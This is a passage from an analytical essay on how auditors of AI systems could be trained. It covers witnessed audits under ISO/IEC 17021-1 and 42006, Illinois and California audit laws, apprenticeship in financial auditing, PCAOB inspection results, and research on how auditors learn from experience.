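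### What an observer can judge

In a witnessed audit, a qualified auditor observes and assesses another during a real audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a competent evaluator to watch every auditor conduct an audit as part of their initial evaluation. Afterwards, the certification body must evaluate each auditor on site from time to time, as often as it judges necessary based on its other information. It must also review the auditor's reports and collect feedback from clients or the market. ISO/IEC 42006 expands the ways of demonstrating competence to include, "where applicable", audits of AI management systems witnessed by an authorised AI auditor.

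Witnessing an audit gives fairly direct evidence of a trainee's conduct and reasoning. Suppose the trainee asks an engineer at the X-ray company how the team tests each new version, and the engineer replies that it runs "the usual checks on hospital data". A weak trainee writes this down and moves on, while a better one asks which hospitals, who looked at the results, and whether a version has ever failed. The observer can see this difference immediately, and can later ask the trainee why three records seemed enough or why they rated a finding as minor.

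It gives much weaker evidence about the detection rate, the share of faults that an auditor finds. Suppose the company has ten faults. Six are gaps in its records, which the observer knows how to spot. The other four are weaknesses in how it tested the software, which neither person has learned to look for. The trainee finds five of the six gaps. The observer notices the one the trainee missed and records a detection rate of five out of six, or 83 per cent, when the true rate is five out of ten, or 50 per cent.

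A second observer with the same background would not help much. An observer who had spent years testing medical software might find some of the other four faults, but nobody could be sure of the total unless someone had planted them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to demonstrate that their methods of evaluating auditors are effective, but it lets them choose the methods. A firm can offer an observer's favourable notes as evidence without knowing what the observer missed.

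The evaluator observing a trainee is also responsible for the trainee's findings. An evaluator who sees the trainee about to miss a gap will step in for the client's sake, and so never learns whether the trainee would have gone back to it later.

### How fast supervisors can multiply

Supervision costs a certification body money because, under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a trainee's hours don't count towards the required audit time. If the X-ray company's audit requires eight auditor-days, the certification body must supply eight days of qualified auditors' time in addition to the trainee's days. The evaluator also has less attention for the client while supervising the trainee.

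Firms also need qualified people away from the client's site. Those who review audit reports or handle appeals must meet the experience criteria for auditors, with some relief for a person who only makes the final decision. The reviewer can't have been on the audit team. A firm with three experienced auditors may therefore need one to lead, one to review and one to supervise trainees elsewhere. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids outsourcing audits to another company. The firm can hire freelance auditors, but they come from the same small group of qualified people.

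A calculation with invented numbers shows how this limits growth. Take a country with 20 qualified supervisors at the start of 2027. A trainee needs one year to complete three supervised audits and become a leader, then another year to conduct three ISO/IEC 42001 audits and become a supervisor. Nobody fails, retires or leaves for a better-paid job. If each supervisor trains *s* new leaders a year, the number of leaders *L* grows as

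*L*(next year) = *L*(this year) + *s* × *L*(last year),

because only people who were already leaders a year ago can supervise now.

| Leaders at the start of | One trainee every two years (*s* = 0.5) | One trainee a year (*s* = 1) | Two trainees a year (*s* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2028 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 2029 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 2030 | 55 | 100 | 220 |
| 2031 | 75 | 160 | 420 |

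In the long run, the total grows by a factor of (1 + √(1 + 4*s*))/2 a year. It doubles every year if each supervisor trains two people a year, but grows by only about 37 per cent a year if each trains one person every two years. The real value of *s* is unknown. Including resignations would lower the figures in every column.

The starting number matters even more than the pace, because every figure in the table scales with it. If the temporary exception admitted 200 security auditors at the start instead of 20, even the slowest column would reach 750 by 2031, far more than the fastest column reaches from 20. This is a strong practical argument for the exception, but also a reason to worry about what those 200 people know, because they would train nearly everyone who followed.

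A shortage of audits can also slow training. In the fast column, 100 supervisors would train 200 people during 2030. Each trainee would need three audits, so they would need 600 in total if every audit has room for one trainee leader. In a market with only 240 audits, at most 80 people could qualify that year, however many supervisors there were. The clause may loosen this limit, because it doesn't clearly require the supervised audits to be AI audits. A firm could then train people on security audits, but its future leaders would get less practice with AI.

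### What Illinois and California require

State laws are now adding to the demand for outside auditors from companies that want certificates and from the labs that have promised the White House to hire them. Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires annual independent audits, while the earlier frontier laws of California and New York do not, the law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

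The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit duty to large frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a register of AI auditors. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) provides for the state to designate "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that assess AI risks.

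| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 | State must set criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| Must anyone buy an audit? | Yes, large frontier developers | No, but audits of controls needed to comply with state law require a registered auditor | No |
| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of engaging frontier-safety experts | The team must "collectively" have the necessary knowledge and skills | The state must consider whether the organisation has "sufficient technical expertise" |
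| Exam or supervised audits | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| Publication | Summary and redacted audit report | Auditor's registration details, but not its audit reports | The organisation reports yearly to the state on its methods, not its findings |

Illinois law sets few requirements for the individuals who do the audits. The auditing firm must have some experience of engaging technical experts in frontier safety, as employees or contractors. Read literally, this covers the firm's past hiring, not the people it sends. The more general requirement of demonstrated competence should stop a firm from relying on an expert who left years ago, but the law doesn't specify how to demonstrate competence. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which has a settled meaning in financial auditing but no obvious equivalent for audits of frontier labs.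 Researchers have proposed accrediting frontier auditors, but the Illinois audits will begin even if no one does.

The law is firmer on conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report, which must list everyone involved and disclose their conflicts.

The law's publication requirement may be its most valuable part for trainees. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. The report covers the audit method, the kinds of information reviewed, the developer's internal controls, and any material deviations from the law and the reasons for them. The developer may redact only what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply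 with other laws, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. If the redactions are light, trainees will have a growing set of real findings to study.

The working papers will be harder to learn from. A developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. But it can restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises, and forbid the auditor to keep or remove any of it. Such restrictions may be reasonable for secrets worth billions, but they could leave an auditing firm with few papers from its first Illinois audit to show the juniors who join the following year. If unredacted reports or the auditor's papers reach the state agency or the attorney general, they are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

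California's register identifies auditors to clients, but the state does not vouch for their ability and must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must list any relevant certifications they hold, but they don't need to hold any. They must also submit their operating procedure, with the basis for any claims they make about its accuracy, reliability or validity. These submissions could provide useful evidence. For example, an auditor who claims to find 90 per cent of biased hiring tools would have to explain where the figure came from. But auditors only have to give such an explanation if they make a claim, and they can redact trade secrets from the procedure.

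AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the client and keep it for at least ten years. Earlier drafts, as summarised by CalMatters, would have prohibited auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The enacted law has no such clause, so secrecy will depend mostly on contracts, professional codes and other law. The law protects an auditor's employees who tell the attorney general or the labour commissioner that they have reasonable cause to believe the auditor is breaking the rules.

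Both states also want auditors to recommend remedies, which certification auditors are not allowed to do. Where appropriate, a California report must describe measures that would fix each deficiency, and an Illinois report must include any recommendations for better compliance. Someone trained under the ISO rules who then works on an Illinois audit will need to learn when they are expected to give advice.

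California's AB 1405 gives licensed accountants an easier route into the market. If they follow their profession's standards, the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence, and treats their reports as meeting its requirements if they cover the required subjects. The profession's standards include a duty of competence, so accountants can't ignore the technical side. But the state will rely on a profession built around financial statements to decide when its members know enough about AI.

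### Whether demand will create the auditors

Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that the Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. The table of state requirements gives this some support. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence at a job that hardly anyone has done, and the law names no body that trains or examines them.

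Supporters reply that professions form when somebody has to buy their services. The Transparency Coalition, which helped lawmakers with these bills, says the state laws give verification organisations a framework in which to begin operating. The argument has considerable merit, because few people will spend years preparing for work that no client wants, and trainees can't do supervised audits until there are audits to supervise. Illinois also allowed almost 18 months between the signing and the first audits.

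Illinois may need only a few auditors. Only a handful of developers are likely to meet the thresholds, and METR's pilot covered four of the largest in a month. Although the pilot was not a full compliance audit, it suggests that a few capable teams could handle the first year's audits. Finding people with the right knowledge and no conflicts of interest is harder, because many experts in frontier safety presumably work for the developers or recently did. From 2029, California will bar a registered auditor from assigning someone to audit a company where that person had a material role in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months.

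Demand for audits is more certain to attract firms that sell them than to produce skilled auditors. A developer in Illinois needs a signed report every year, and chooses and pays the firm that writes it. A report that missed a serious fault would meet this need as well as one that correctly found none, at least until the fault caused harm. The ban on payment by results removes the most direct incentive to go easy on a client, but an auditor can still hope for next year's contract. Publication should help more, because rival auditors and researchers will be able to compare methods and ask why one firm never checked something that another did.

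According to the Transparency Coalition, Virginia's legislature has directed a commission to investigate and recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, and could consider a bill in early 2027. If Virginia requires supervised audits for a licence, it will need a temporary rule for the first supervisors, as ISO did. It could make that rule stricter by requiring anyone who qualifies through experience in another field to complete some AI audits within a year or two to keep the licence.

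## How financial auditors learn, and where that fails

Accounting firms also keep their clients' files confidential, but they hire beginners and then train them on those files. A trainee accepts the firm's duty of confidentiality, joins a team and starts testing a real company's accounts while studying for professional exams. This system is the nearest model for states that want to license AI auditors, as Virginia may.

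### Three years on client files

A graduate training for the ACA qualification at a British accounting firm must spend at least three years in a training agreement, complete 450 days of relevant work and pass 14 exams, according to the *ACA Handbook* that the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) writes for employers. In the handbook's sample timetable, the trainee takes six exams in the first year and the last two, both case studies, in the final six months. Courses and exam days don't count towards the 450 days, according to ICAEW's *ACA Approved Training Regulations* (2025).

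Juniors start with simple tasks, such as checking a bank reconciliation, which explains why the balance in the company's books differs from the one on its bank statement. They also often search for unrecorded liabilities, which are bills that the company owed at the end of the year but left out of its accounts. If the year ended on 31 December, the junior lists the large payments from the following weeks and finds the invoice for each. An invoice for roof repairs finished on 18 December belongs in the old year, so if the company recorded it in January, the junior has found an error. The junior describes the error in the working papers, which contain the tests, evidence and reasoning behind the audit's conclusions.

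Trainees repeat these tasks at different companies and gradually take on harder ones. A sample trainee's log entry from ICAEW covers a food manufacturer with a turnover of £40 million, a listed software company and a law practice. The trainee tested debtors and creditors for the first time and checked bank reconciliations, as they had on earlier audits. They were also doing pension scheme work for the fourth time, so they could coach a more junior colleague.

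Every six months, the employer and trainee spend about an hour reviewing the trainee's progress. They discuss one of ICAEW's invented ethics scenarios and one real ethical problem from work.

Trainees can finish three years of training with little audit experience, because they can spend the 450 days on tax or insolvency. Anyone who wants to sign UK audit reports also needs the UK Audit Qualification, which requires 240 days of audit experience. Trainees record which companies they audited and what they did, and only someone who holds the qualification can comment on and approve the entries.

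The American rules require less. According to the California Board of Accountancy's *CPA Licensure Experience Requirements*, a certified public accountant (CPA) needs 12 months of supervised experience. To sign audit reports, the accountant must also have spent at least 500 hours on audits or similar work, and a licensed supervisor must give an opinion on whether the accountant understands the professional standards.

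| | UK chartered accountant with Audit Qualification | California CPA who can sign audit reports | AI management-system auditor under ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General experience | 450 days over at least three years | 12 months | Four years in data protection or IT, and one year related to AI |
| Audit experience | 240 days | 500 hours, or about 63 days | Ten days or three audits |
| Exams or training | 14 exams | Uniform CPA Exam | At least 24 hours of training |

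California is about to change its general requirement. From January 2027, applicants can qualify with a bachelor's degree and two years of experience, or a master's degree and one year. The old route stays open until the end of 2028. The California Board of Accountancy's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2026) attributes the change partly to a steady fall in the number of people entering the profession. It also notes that the vast majority of states have dropped the requirement for audit experience. California set up a taskforce in 2022 to consider doing the same, but decided to keep the requirement.

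Other states are also accepting work experience in place of some study. The national model law now lets candidates replace 30 credits of university study with a second year of experience (Liger-Burton, 2025, *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*). The profession is therefore relying more on what people learn at work.

### How a corrected working paper teaches

A senior auditor checks the junior's working papers in detail. A manager then reads them alongside the rest of the file, and a partner reviews the most important judgements before signing the audit report. At each stage, the reviewer can send back written notes.

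Juniors learn more from some notes than from others. If the junior's search for unrecorded liabilities covered only payments in January, one senior might write "extend to the end of February", while another might ask how long the company usually takes to pay its suppliers. The junior looks it up, finds it takes 60 days, and realises that the bills most likely to be missing from December's accounts were still unpaid in January. Either note leads the junior to correct this file, but the question will probably help with the next one too.

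*Coaching Today's Auditors*, a study of these reviews, tested what makes a senior write the second kind of note. In an experiment, 132 practising audit seniors reviewed a working paper on this task that contained planted errors. The researchers varied whether seniors were told that the preparer worked in their own office or in one abroad, and whether the preparer was likely to return for next year's audit. Seniors identified more with local preparers and did more to develop their skills. Seniors also coached preparers more when they expected them back, because they expected to benefit themselves.

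Seniors who coached more found more of the planted errors, although coaching took more time. This is encouraging for firms that worry that coaching gets in the way of checking. But the researchers measured how much each senior coached and didn't assign it at random, so coaching may not have caused the better detection, and careful reviewers may simply do both well.

Supervisors spend little of their time coaching. The study cites earlier research in which they spent up to 30 per cent of their time on review and about a fifth of that on coaching. Coaching therefore took at most about 6 per cent of their working time, or roughly 2.4 hours in a 40-hour week.

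Westermann, Bedard and Earley (2015), in *Learning the "Craft" of Auditing*, interviewed 30 newer and more experienced partners at one of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The partners said auditors pick up technical knowledge mainly on the job, from the other members of their team. They worried that this was getting harder because supervisors were reluctant to give candid feedback, regulatory and economic pressures had grown, and technology distracted people and reduced the time they spent together.

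These interviews are good evidence of how partners think they learned, but weaker evidence that the method works. The partners interviewed had all succeeded under it, while people who learned little and left were not included. The interviews also don't measure how many errors the partners could find.

Reviewers can also miss problems because they see only what the junior wrote down. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) describes an experiment in which young auditors were reluctant to ask an experienced client for more evidence. Only 35 per cent did so when they had to ask in person, compared with 69 per cent when they could send an email. Their working papers were often vague, which made it hard for a reviewer to notice that anything was missing, though a senior in the same room might have noticed the hesitation.

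### A public record without client names

Confidentiality is one of ICAEW's ethical principles, and a trainee who changes firms can't take a client's file along. But students anywhere can read about failed audits. A listed company that finds a serious error in its published accounts has to correct and reissue them, which is called a restatement. When investors sue auditors, the court judgment can describe in detail what the audit team did. Regulators publish enforcement orders that explain why they punished a firm or partner.

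Most of these sources appear only after something has gone badly wrong, and their number varies. Enforcement against auditors in the United States fell by 33 per cent in 2025, and total penalties fell by 66 per cent to $17.9 million, according to BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025*.

Inspection reports provide a steadier supply. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. It is the only US regulator with inspection powers that must publish a report on each inspection, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. It publishes more than 150 reports a year. The PCAOB (2026) also offers key information from them as datasets that anyone can download.

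The reports name the audit firm but identify each client only by a letter and an industry. The PCAOB keeps criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm fails to deal with them in that time. This gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but it also means outsiders rarely learn about the problems firms fix.

### One finding as a teaching case

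The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes serious deficiencies in eight audits. One client, "Issuer G", is a financial company with commercial loans. Each year, it has to estimate how much of the money it has lent won't be repaid. The estimate depends partly on a risk rating for each loan, so a rating that is too optimistic can make the company look healthier than it is.

To guard against this, the company has a separate loan review team check the ratings for a sample of loans every year. The team decides which lending units it needs to cover, and the company's audit committee approves the plan and monitors the results. KPMG chose to test this check in its audit of the company's internal controls. The team hadn't finished its work in all the planned units, and KPMG's auditors failed to evaluate this.

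A teacher could turn this into an exercise with invented numbers. Students receive nine completed reviews, the minutes of the meeting at which the committee discussed them, and a plan that lists twelve lending units. The reviews are all thorough and the minutes are properly signed. The students have to decide whether the control worked. Those who check only the reviews and minutes will probably pass it, while those who compare the reviews with the plan will notice that three are missing and have to ask which units nobody reviewed and whether the riskiest loans were in them.

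An AI auditor could make the same mistake at the company that sells X-ray software. Its plan might require a yearly accuracy test at each of twelve hospitals, and the auditor could be reassured by nine good test reports when there should be twelve.

The published finding is one paragraph long and omits details a teacher would want, such as the number of unfinished reviews and how the audit team went wrong. The auditors may never have compared the reviews with the plan, or they may have seen the gap and thought it harmless. Trainees would need practice in checking completeness to avoid the first mistake, and in judging what a gap means to avoid the second. The finding also doesn't establish whether the company's loan estimate was wrong. The PCAOB warns that such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts contain a material error, because its inspectors see the auditor's file and public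 documents but have no direct access to the client's books.

Reading all eight findings together partly makes up for the missing detail. In three of the audits, KPMG tested a control that consisted of a review by someone at the client, but didn't evaluate what the reviewer did. In another, the auditors tested the value of some assets mainly by reading a specialist's memorandum and comparing some of its assumptions with the client's policy. Three of the eight were KPMG's first audits of the client. A junior who worked on one of these audits might blame the mistake on bad luck or a difficult client, but a student with the whole report can see that KPMG's auditors repeatedly accepted signs that a check had been done and didn't examine the check itself.

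### What inspection results say about training

The Big Four's latest inspection results look excellent. In its 2025 inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 8 per cent of the audits it reviewed (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). A serious deficiency means the firm signed its report without gathering enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion.

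| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Results elsewhere are worse. The PCAOB expected a deficiency rate of 39 per cent for 2024 across all the firms it inspected. Inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

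These percentages don't measure the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky. At KPMG in 2025, they chose 48 of the 64 audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a specialist team picked the other four. All eight deficient audits were among the 48. The clean result for the random group is encouraging, but 12 audits is a small sample. If a fifth of the firm's audits were deficient, 12 chosen at random would still all pass about 7 per cent of the time.

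The improvement since 2024 is also hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog calculates that chance alone would produce such a fall about once in 14,000 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. The firms may be auditing better, but CLS Blue Sky Blog suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, had recently replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, which might mean that some firms got findings removed. The blog admits that this is speculation, and the law keeps discussions between firms and inspectors secret.

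Whichever explanation is right, we can learn little about apprenticeship from these figures. The Big Four's rate was 12 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It then rose to 26 per cent in 2022 and fell to 8 per cent in 2025. Accountants' training didn't get much worse and then much better in five years, and most of the partners who signed these audits had qualified long before. BDO's auditors need the same licences as Deloitte's, yet BDO's rate in 2025 was nearly seven times as high. How a firm chooses its clients, staffs its audits and checks its work probably matters at least as much as how its people originally qualified.

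The results show that apprenticeship alone is not enough. Even experienced auditors who trained for years on real files sometimes sign opinions without enough evidence, and it took other experts to notice. A certification body that relies on supervised audits to train AI auditors should expect the same failures.

### How often auditors find fraud

Inspection results measure whether auditors did enough work rather than how often they find what is wrong, which fraud statistics seem to test more directly. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases of fraud by people against the organisations they work for. External auditors were the first to detect 2 per cent of the 2,402 cases in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). Tips uncovered 43 per cent, internal auditors 15 per cent and reviews by managers 13 per cent.

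The 2 per cent is a share of the frauds that somebody found, not a detection rate. Most of these frauds are also ones that an external audit isn't designed to catch. Theft and misuse of assets occurred in 90 per cent of the cases, with a median loss of $100,000, which can be too small to matter in a large company's accounts. Only 6 per cent involved false financial statements, the type of fraud that external auditors mainly look for. If auditors had been first to find a third of those and nothing else, they would still account for only 2 per cent of all cases. Some of the organisations may not have had an external audit, and nobody can count the frauds that audits deterred.

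The ACFE also found that frauds involving false financial statements lasted a median of 24 months, so at a company with yearly audits, a typical one would have gone undetected through at least one audit.

Rarity may explain part of this, because few auditors get to practise on a real fraud. KPMG's inspection report gives a rough idea of how rare fraud is. Between 2023 and 2025, the PCAOB reviewed parts of 186 KPMG audits, and a client corrected a misstatement in its accounts in connection with two of those reviews, or about 1 per cent. The true rate of fraud is unknown, because the group had more risky audits than usual, a misstatement can be an honest mistake, and inspectors can miss a fraud.

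Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of audited companies have a material fraud in a given year, and that a trainee works on six audits a year for three years. The chance that at least one of those 18 audits involves a fraud is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17 per cent, so about five in six trainees would qualify without working on an audit that involved fraud. If only 0.1 per cent of companies have a material fraud, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Even a trainee who works on such an audit may not see the fraud, because they may be checking bank reconciliations when the fraud is in the sales figures.

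Apprentice auditors get a lot of practice with ordinary errors and very little with the failures that matter most. If a junior misses an unrecorded invoice, the senior can point it out the same week, but a whole team that misses a fraud will think the audit went well and may learn the wrong lesson from it. This is a good reason for accountants to study other people's failures, and for researchers to test auditors' judgement in the laboratory.

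### Cheating on exams

Auditors also take internal training exams, and some have cheated on them. In 2019, the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because staff had altered past audit work after the firm obtained stolen information about upcoming PCAOB inspections, and partly because auditors had cheated on these exams. They had shared answers, and some had changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark. At times, people passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct.

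In 2022, the SEC fined EY $100 million. Dozens of its auditors had sent or received answer keys for the ethics exam that accountants take to become CPAs, and hundreds had cheated on courses they needed to keep their licences. EY had also misled the SEC during the investigation. In 2024, the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after hundreds of its staff had shared answers to mandatory training tests over about five years.

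These cases show that a firm's record of passed tests can be worthless as evidence of what its auditors know. They don't show whether the people who cheated were worse at auditing, since some may have known the material and wanted to save time. They also don't show how common cheating is, because the penalties cover only the firms that regulators caught. Auditors at these firms worked under a code of ethics and a regulator and had careers to lose, so companies that sell online exams to would-be AI auditors can't assume that their candidates will behave better. Employers should treat a certificate from an unsupervised exam with some caution.

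### Offshore teams, remote work and AI

Juniors learned from simple tests partly because someone had to do those tests anyway, but firms can now get them done in other ways, such as sending them to offshore service centres. The PCAOB made this practice one of its specialist team's main subjects in the 2025 inspection of KPMG, although the report doesn't give separate results for offshore work.

Offshoring could harm training both at home and abroad. A junior in Chicago who receives a finished bank reconciliation from abroad never learns how tedious and revealing it is to prepare one. The person who prepared it may also get less coaching. In the *Coaching Today's Auditors* experiment, seniors coached preparers in foreign offices less, and reviewers may treat offshore centres the same way. The seniors coached preparers in either place more when they expected to work with them again, so firms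 could reduce the problem at little cost by keeping the same offshore staff on the same audits each year and telling everyone in advance.

Most of the evidence on remote work is about what people prefer or remember. *How Interactive Dynamics in Audit Workpaper Reviews Drive Quality and Growth*, from the Washington state accountants' society (WSCPA), reports survey data in which 92 per cent of reviewers and 97 per cent of preparers preferred to discuss review notes face to face. *How remote work affected early career auditors*, in the Journal of Accountancy, draws on interviews with six experienced auditors, held about three years after the pandemic began, and concludes that people learn and build relationships differently when they work remotely. Neither article compares how many errors office-trained and home-trained juniors find.

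AI may eventually remove more junior work than either of these. Matching payments to invoices is an obvious candidate because it involves comparing dates and amounts across many similar documents. EY and Deloitte partly credit technology for their 2025 inspection results. EY told Ho and Flook that its 5 per cent rate was a "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, while Deloitte described its approach as "human-led, AI-powered". Neither statement separates the effect of AI from that of better staff or a more lenient inspector, and neither describes the work juniors now do.

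Losing these tasks could help some trainees. A junior who checks 25 ordinary payments may see one odd invoice or none. If software checks every payment and flags the 20 strangest for the junior to review, the junior gets far more practice at deciding what an odd invoice means. But people learn what looks odd by seeing a lot of what is normal. Someone who sees only the software's selection also can't notice what it left out, which is an especially serious weakness in a future AI auditor.

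Any damage will take years to appear in the inspection figures. The juniors who missed out on simple tests in 2026 will be managers in the early 2030s, and until then people who trained the old way will be checking their work. A firm's deficiency rates could fall throughout that period even as its next generation of reviewers learned less than the last. To find out sooner, the firm would have to test its juniors directly, for example by giving them working papers with planted errors and comparing each year's results.

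### Where the comparison breaks down

AI auditing can't simply copy this apprenticeship, because financial auditors work with much more settled rules. When the senior corrects the junior about the roof repairs, both can look up which year the cost belongs to, and almost any other accountant would agree. The PCAOB can cite a numbered paragraph of an auditing standard for each deficiency. AI auditors have ISO/IEC 42001 for management systems, but no comparable rule for how many tumours an X-ray program may miss. Brundage and colleagues, who want a body like the PCAOB for frontier AI, say the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors are nascent. A supervisor in AI auditing will often teach a personal opinion, and the trainee may not be able to tell it from an established rule.

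Financial audits also repeat every year. A company's accounts keep much the same structure, so a junior can start from last year's file and see how someone else handled the problem. Certification audits of AI management systems follow a similar yearly schedule, but an AI system can change greatly between two visits, so last year's tests may be a poor guide. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks.

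Financial and AI audits probably differ most in how people discover that an audit was wrong. False accounts are difficult to keep up because invented invoices bring in no cash, and the company still has to repay its loans. The error often surfaces within a few years, and investigators can then search the working papers for the test that should have caught it. Some AI failures will also surface, such as when a doctor finds a tumour that the software missed. Others may leave no trace that anyone would connect to the audit. If a retailer's hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, she sees only a rejection email, and the auditor who approved the software never hears about her.

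## Whether simulated cases teach people to find real failures

Auditors can't learn from mistakes they never hear about, however many more audits they do. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for practice to produce real skill. The work has to contain reliable clues to what is going on, and people need enough opportunity to learn those clues. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Klein had studied the successes of people such as fire commanders.

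One of their examples is nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and compiled a list of signs, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. They then used the list to build a training programme for new nurses. The nurses had presumably learned the signs because each baby's condition soon showed whether they had been right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also argue that expertise grows only from experience that gives people immediate, accurate feedback.

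Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

### Why real audits can teach badly

An auditor could acquire a false belief in a similar way. Suppose an auditor thoroughly tests the AI systems of ten companies with untidy records and finds serious faults at four. The auditor checks ten companies with tidy records only lightly, finds nothing, and concludes that tidy records are a sign of sound AI. If four of the tidy companies had the same faults, the auditor's experience would never correct the belief, and each further light check would strengthen it.

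Financial auditors get comments from the seniors who review their files, but *Audit Category Knowledge as a Precondition to Learning from Experience* (Bonner, Libby and Nelson, 1997) notes that these comments may come late or leave out what kind of error the auditor made. In *Learning from Errors* (2017), an exploratory study of Dutch auditors, participants recognised the value of being open about their mistakes but rarely were, because they feared blame.

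Faults that everyone misses don't appear in the statistics. Caster, Massey and Wright point out that research on accounting errors has focused mainly on those that auditors detected, on the assumption that few others exist or that the others are similar. A course could be built on the same assumption. If an author bases cases on the findings in a certification body's files, students will practise finding the faults that that body's auditors already find.

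Kahneman and Klein use auditors as an example of people who are expert in only part of their job. Auditors may be good at judging hard data, such as the money customers owe, but much worse at judging signs of fraud. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from a personal communication with another researcher, but the example fits the two conditions. Auditors soon find out whether a customer has paid, while a successful fraud stays hidden. In AI auditing, a missing impact assessment resembles the unpaid bill because anyone can confirm it, but it may take years to find out whether the X-ray company tested its software on the right patients.

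Simulated cases can give students the feedback they lack when real findings are confidential. Whoever writes a case knows where the faults are and can tell students the same afternoon which ones they missed. It is harder to make the case similar enough to real audits that students can apply what they learned.

### What years on the job add

*Experience and Error Frequency Knowledge as Potential Determinants of Audit Expertise* (Ashton, 1991) examined whether auditors learn from experience how often particular errors occur in financial statements. According to a summary in *The Effects of Experience and Task-Specific Knowledge on Auditors’ Performance* (Tirta and Sholihin, 2004), how many months auditors had worked did not correlate with the accuracy of their estimates. Time spent on audits in the relevant industry did not explain the differences between auditors either. Even the most experienced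 auditors had encountered few errors themselves, and they seemed to know only the most common causes and effects.

Nelson, Libby and Bonner (1995), in *Knowledge Structure and the Estimation of Conditional Probabilities in Audit Planning*, cite Ashton's study more favourably, as evidence that auditors do learn error frequencies from experience. Both readings could be right if auditors learn the common errors early and then learn little about the rare ones. Tirta and Sholihin also report the objection that some studies may find no benefit from experience because their tasks need only knowledge that people gain early in their careers.

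Tirta and Sholihin gave a fraud case to 64 auditors and 42 students. Participants with specific knowledge of fraud assessed it better, and experience combined with fraud training also improved performance. In *Validating Auditors Assumptions*, Hollingsworth studied 96 auditors with about two to nineteen years of experience and found that how well they performed was related to formal training but not to on-the-job training. This gives some support to formal courses, though auditors who receive more training may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

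People can also know something and fail to use it. Nelson and colleagues showed 47 auditors from one large firm a series of accounting errors on a computer, then asked how common different kinds were and how the auditors would divide their time in an audit. The auditors, who had a little over three years' experience on average, mentally grouped errors mainly by what had gone wrong, such as a sale recorded in the wrong year. Their answers reflected the errors they had just seen when they were asked which part of the business a type of mistake came from, but not when they were asked which mistakes to expect in a particular part of the business. Audit plans are usually organised by part of the business.

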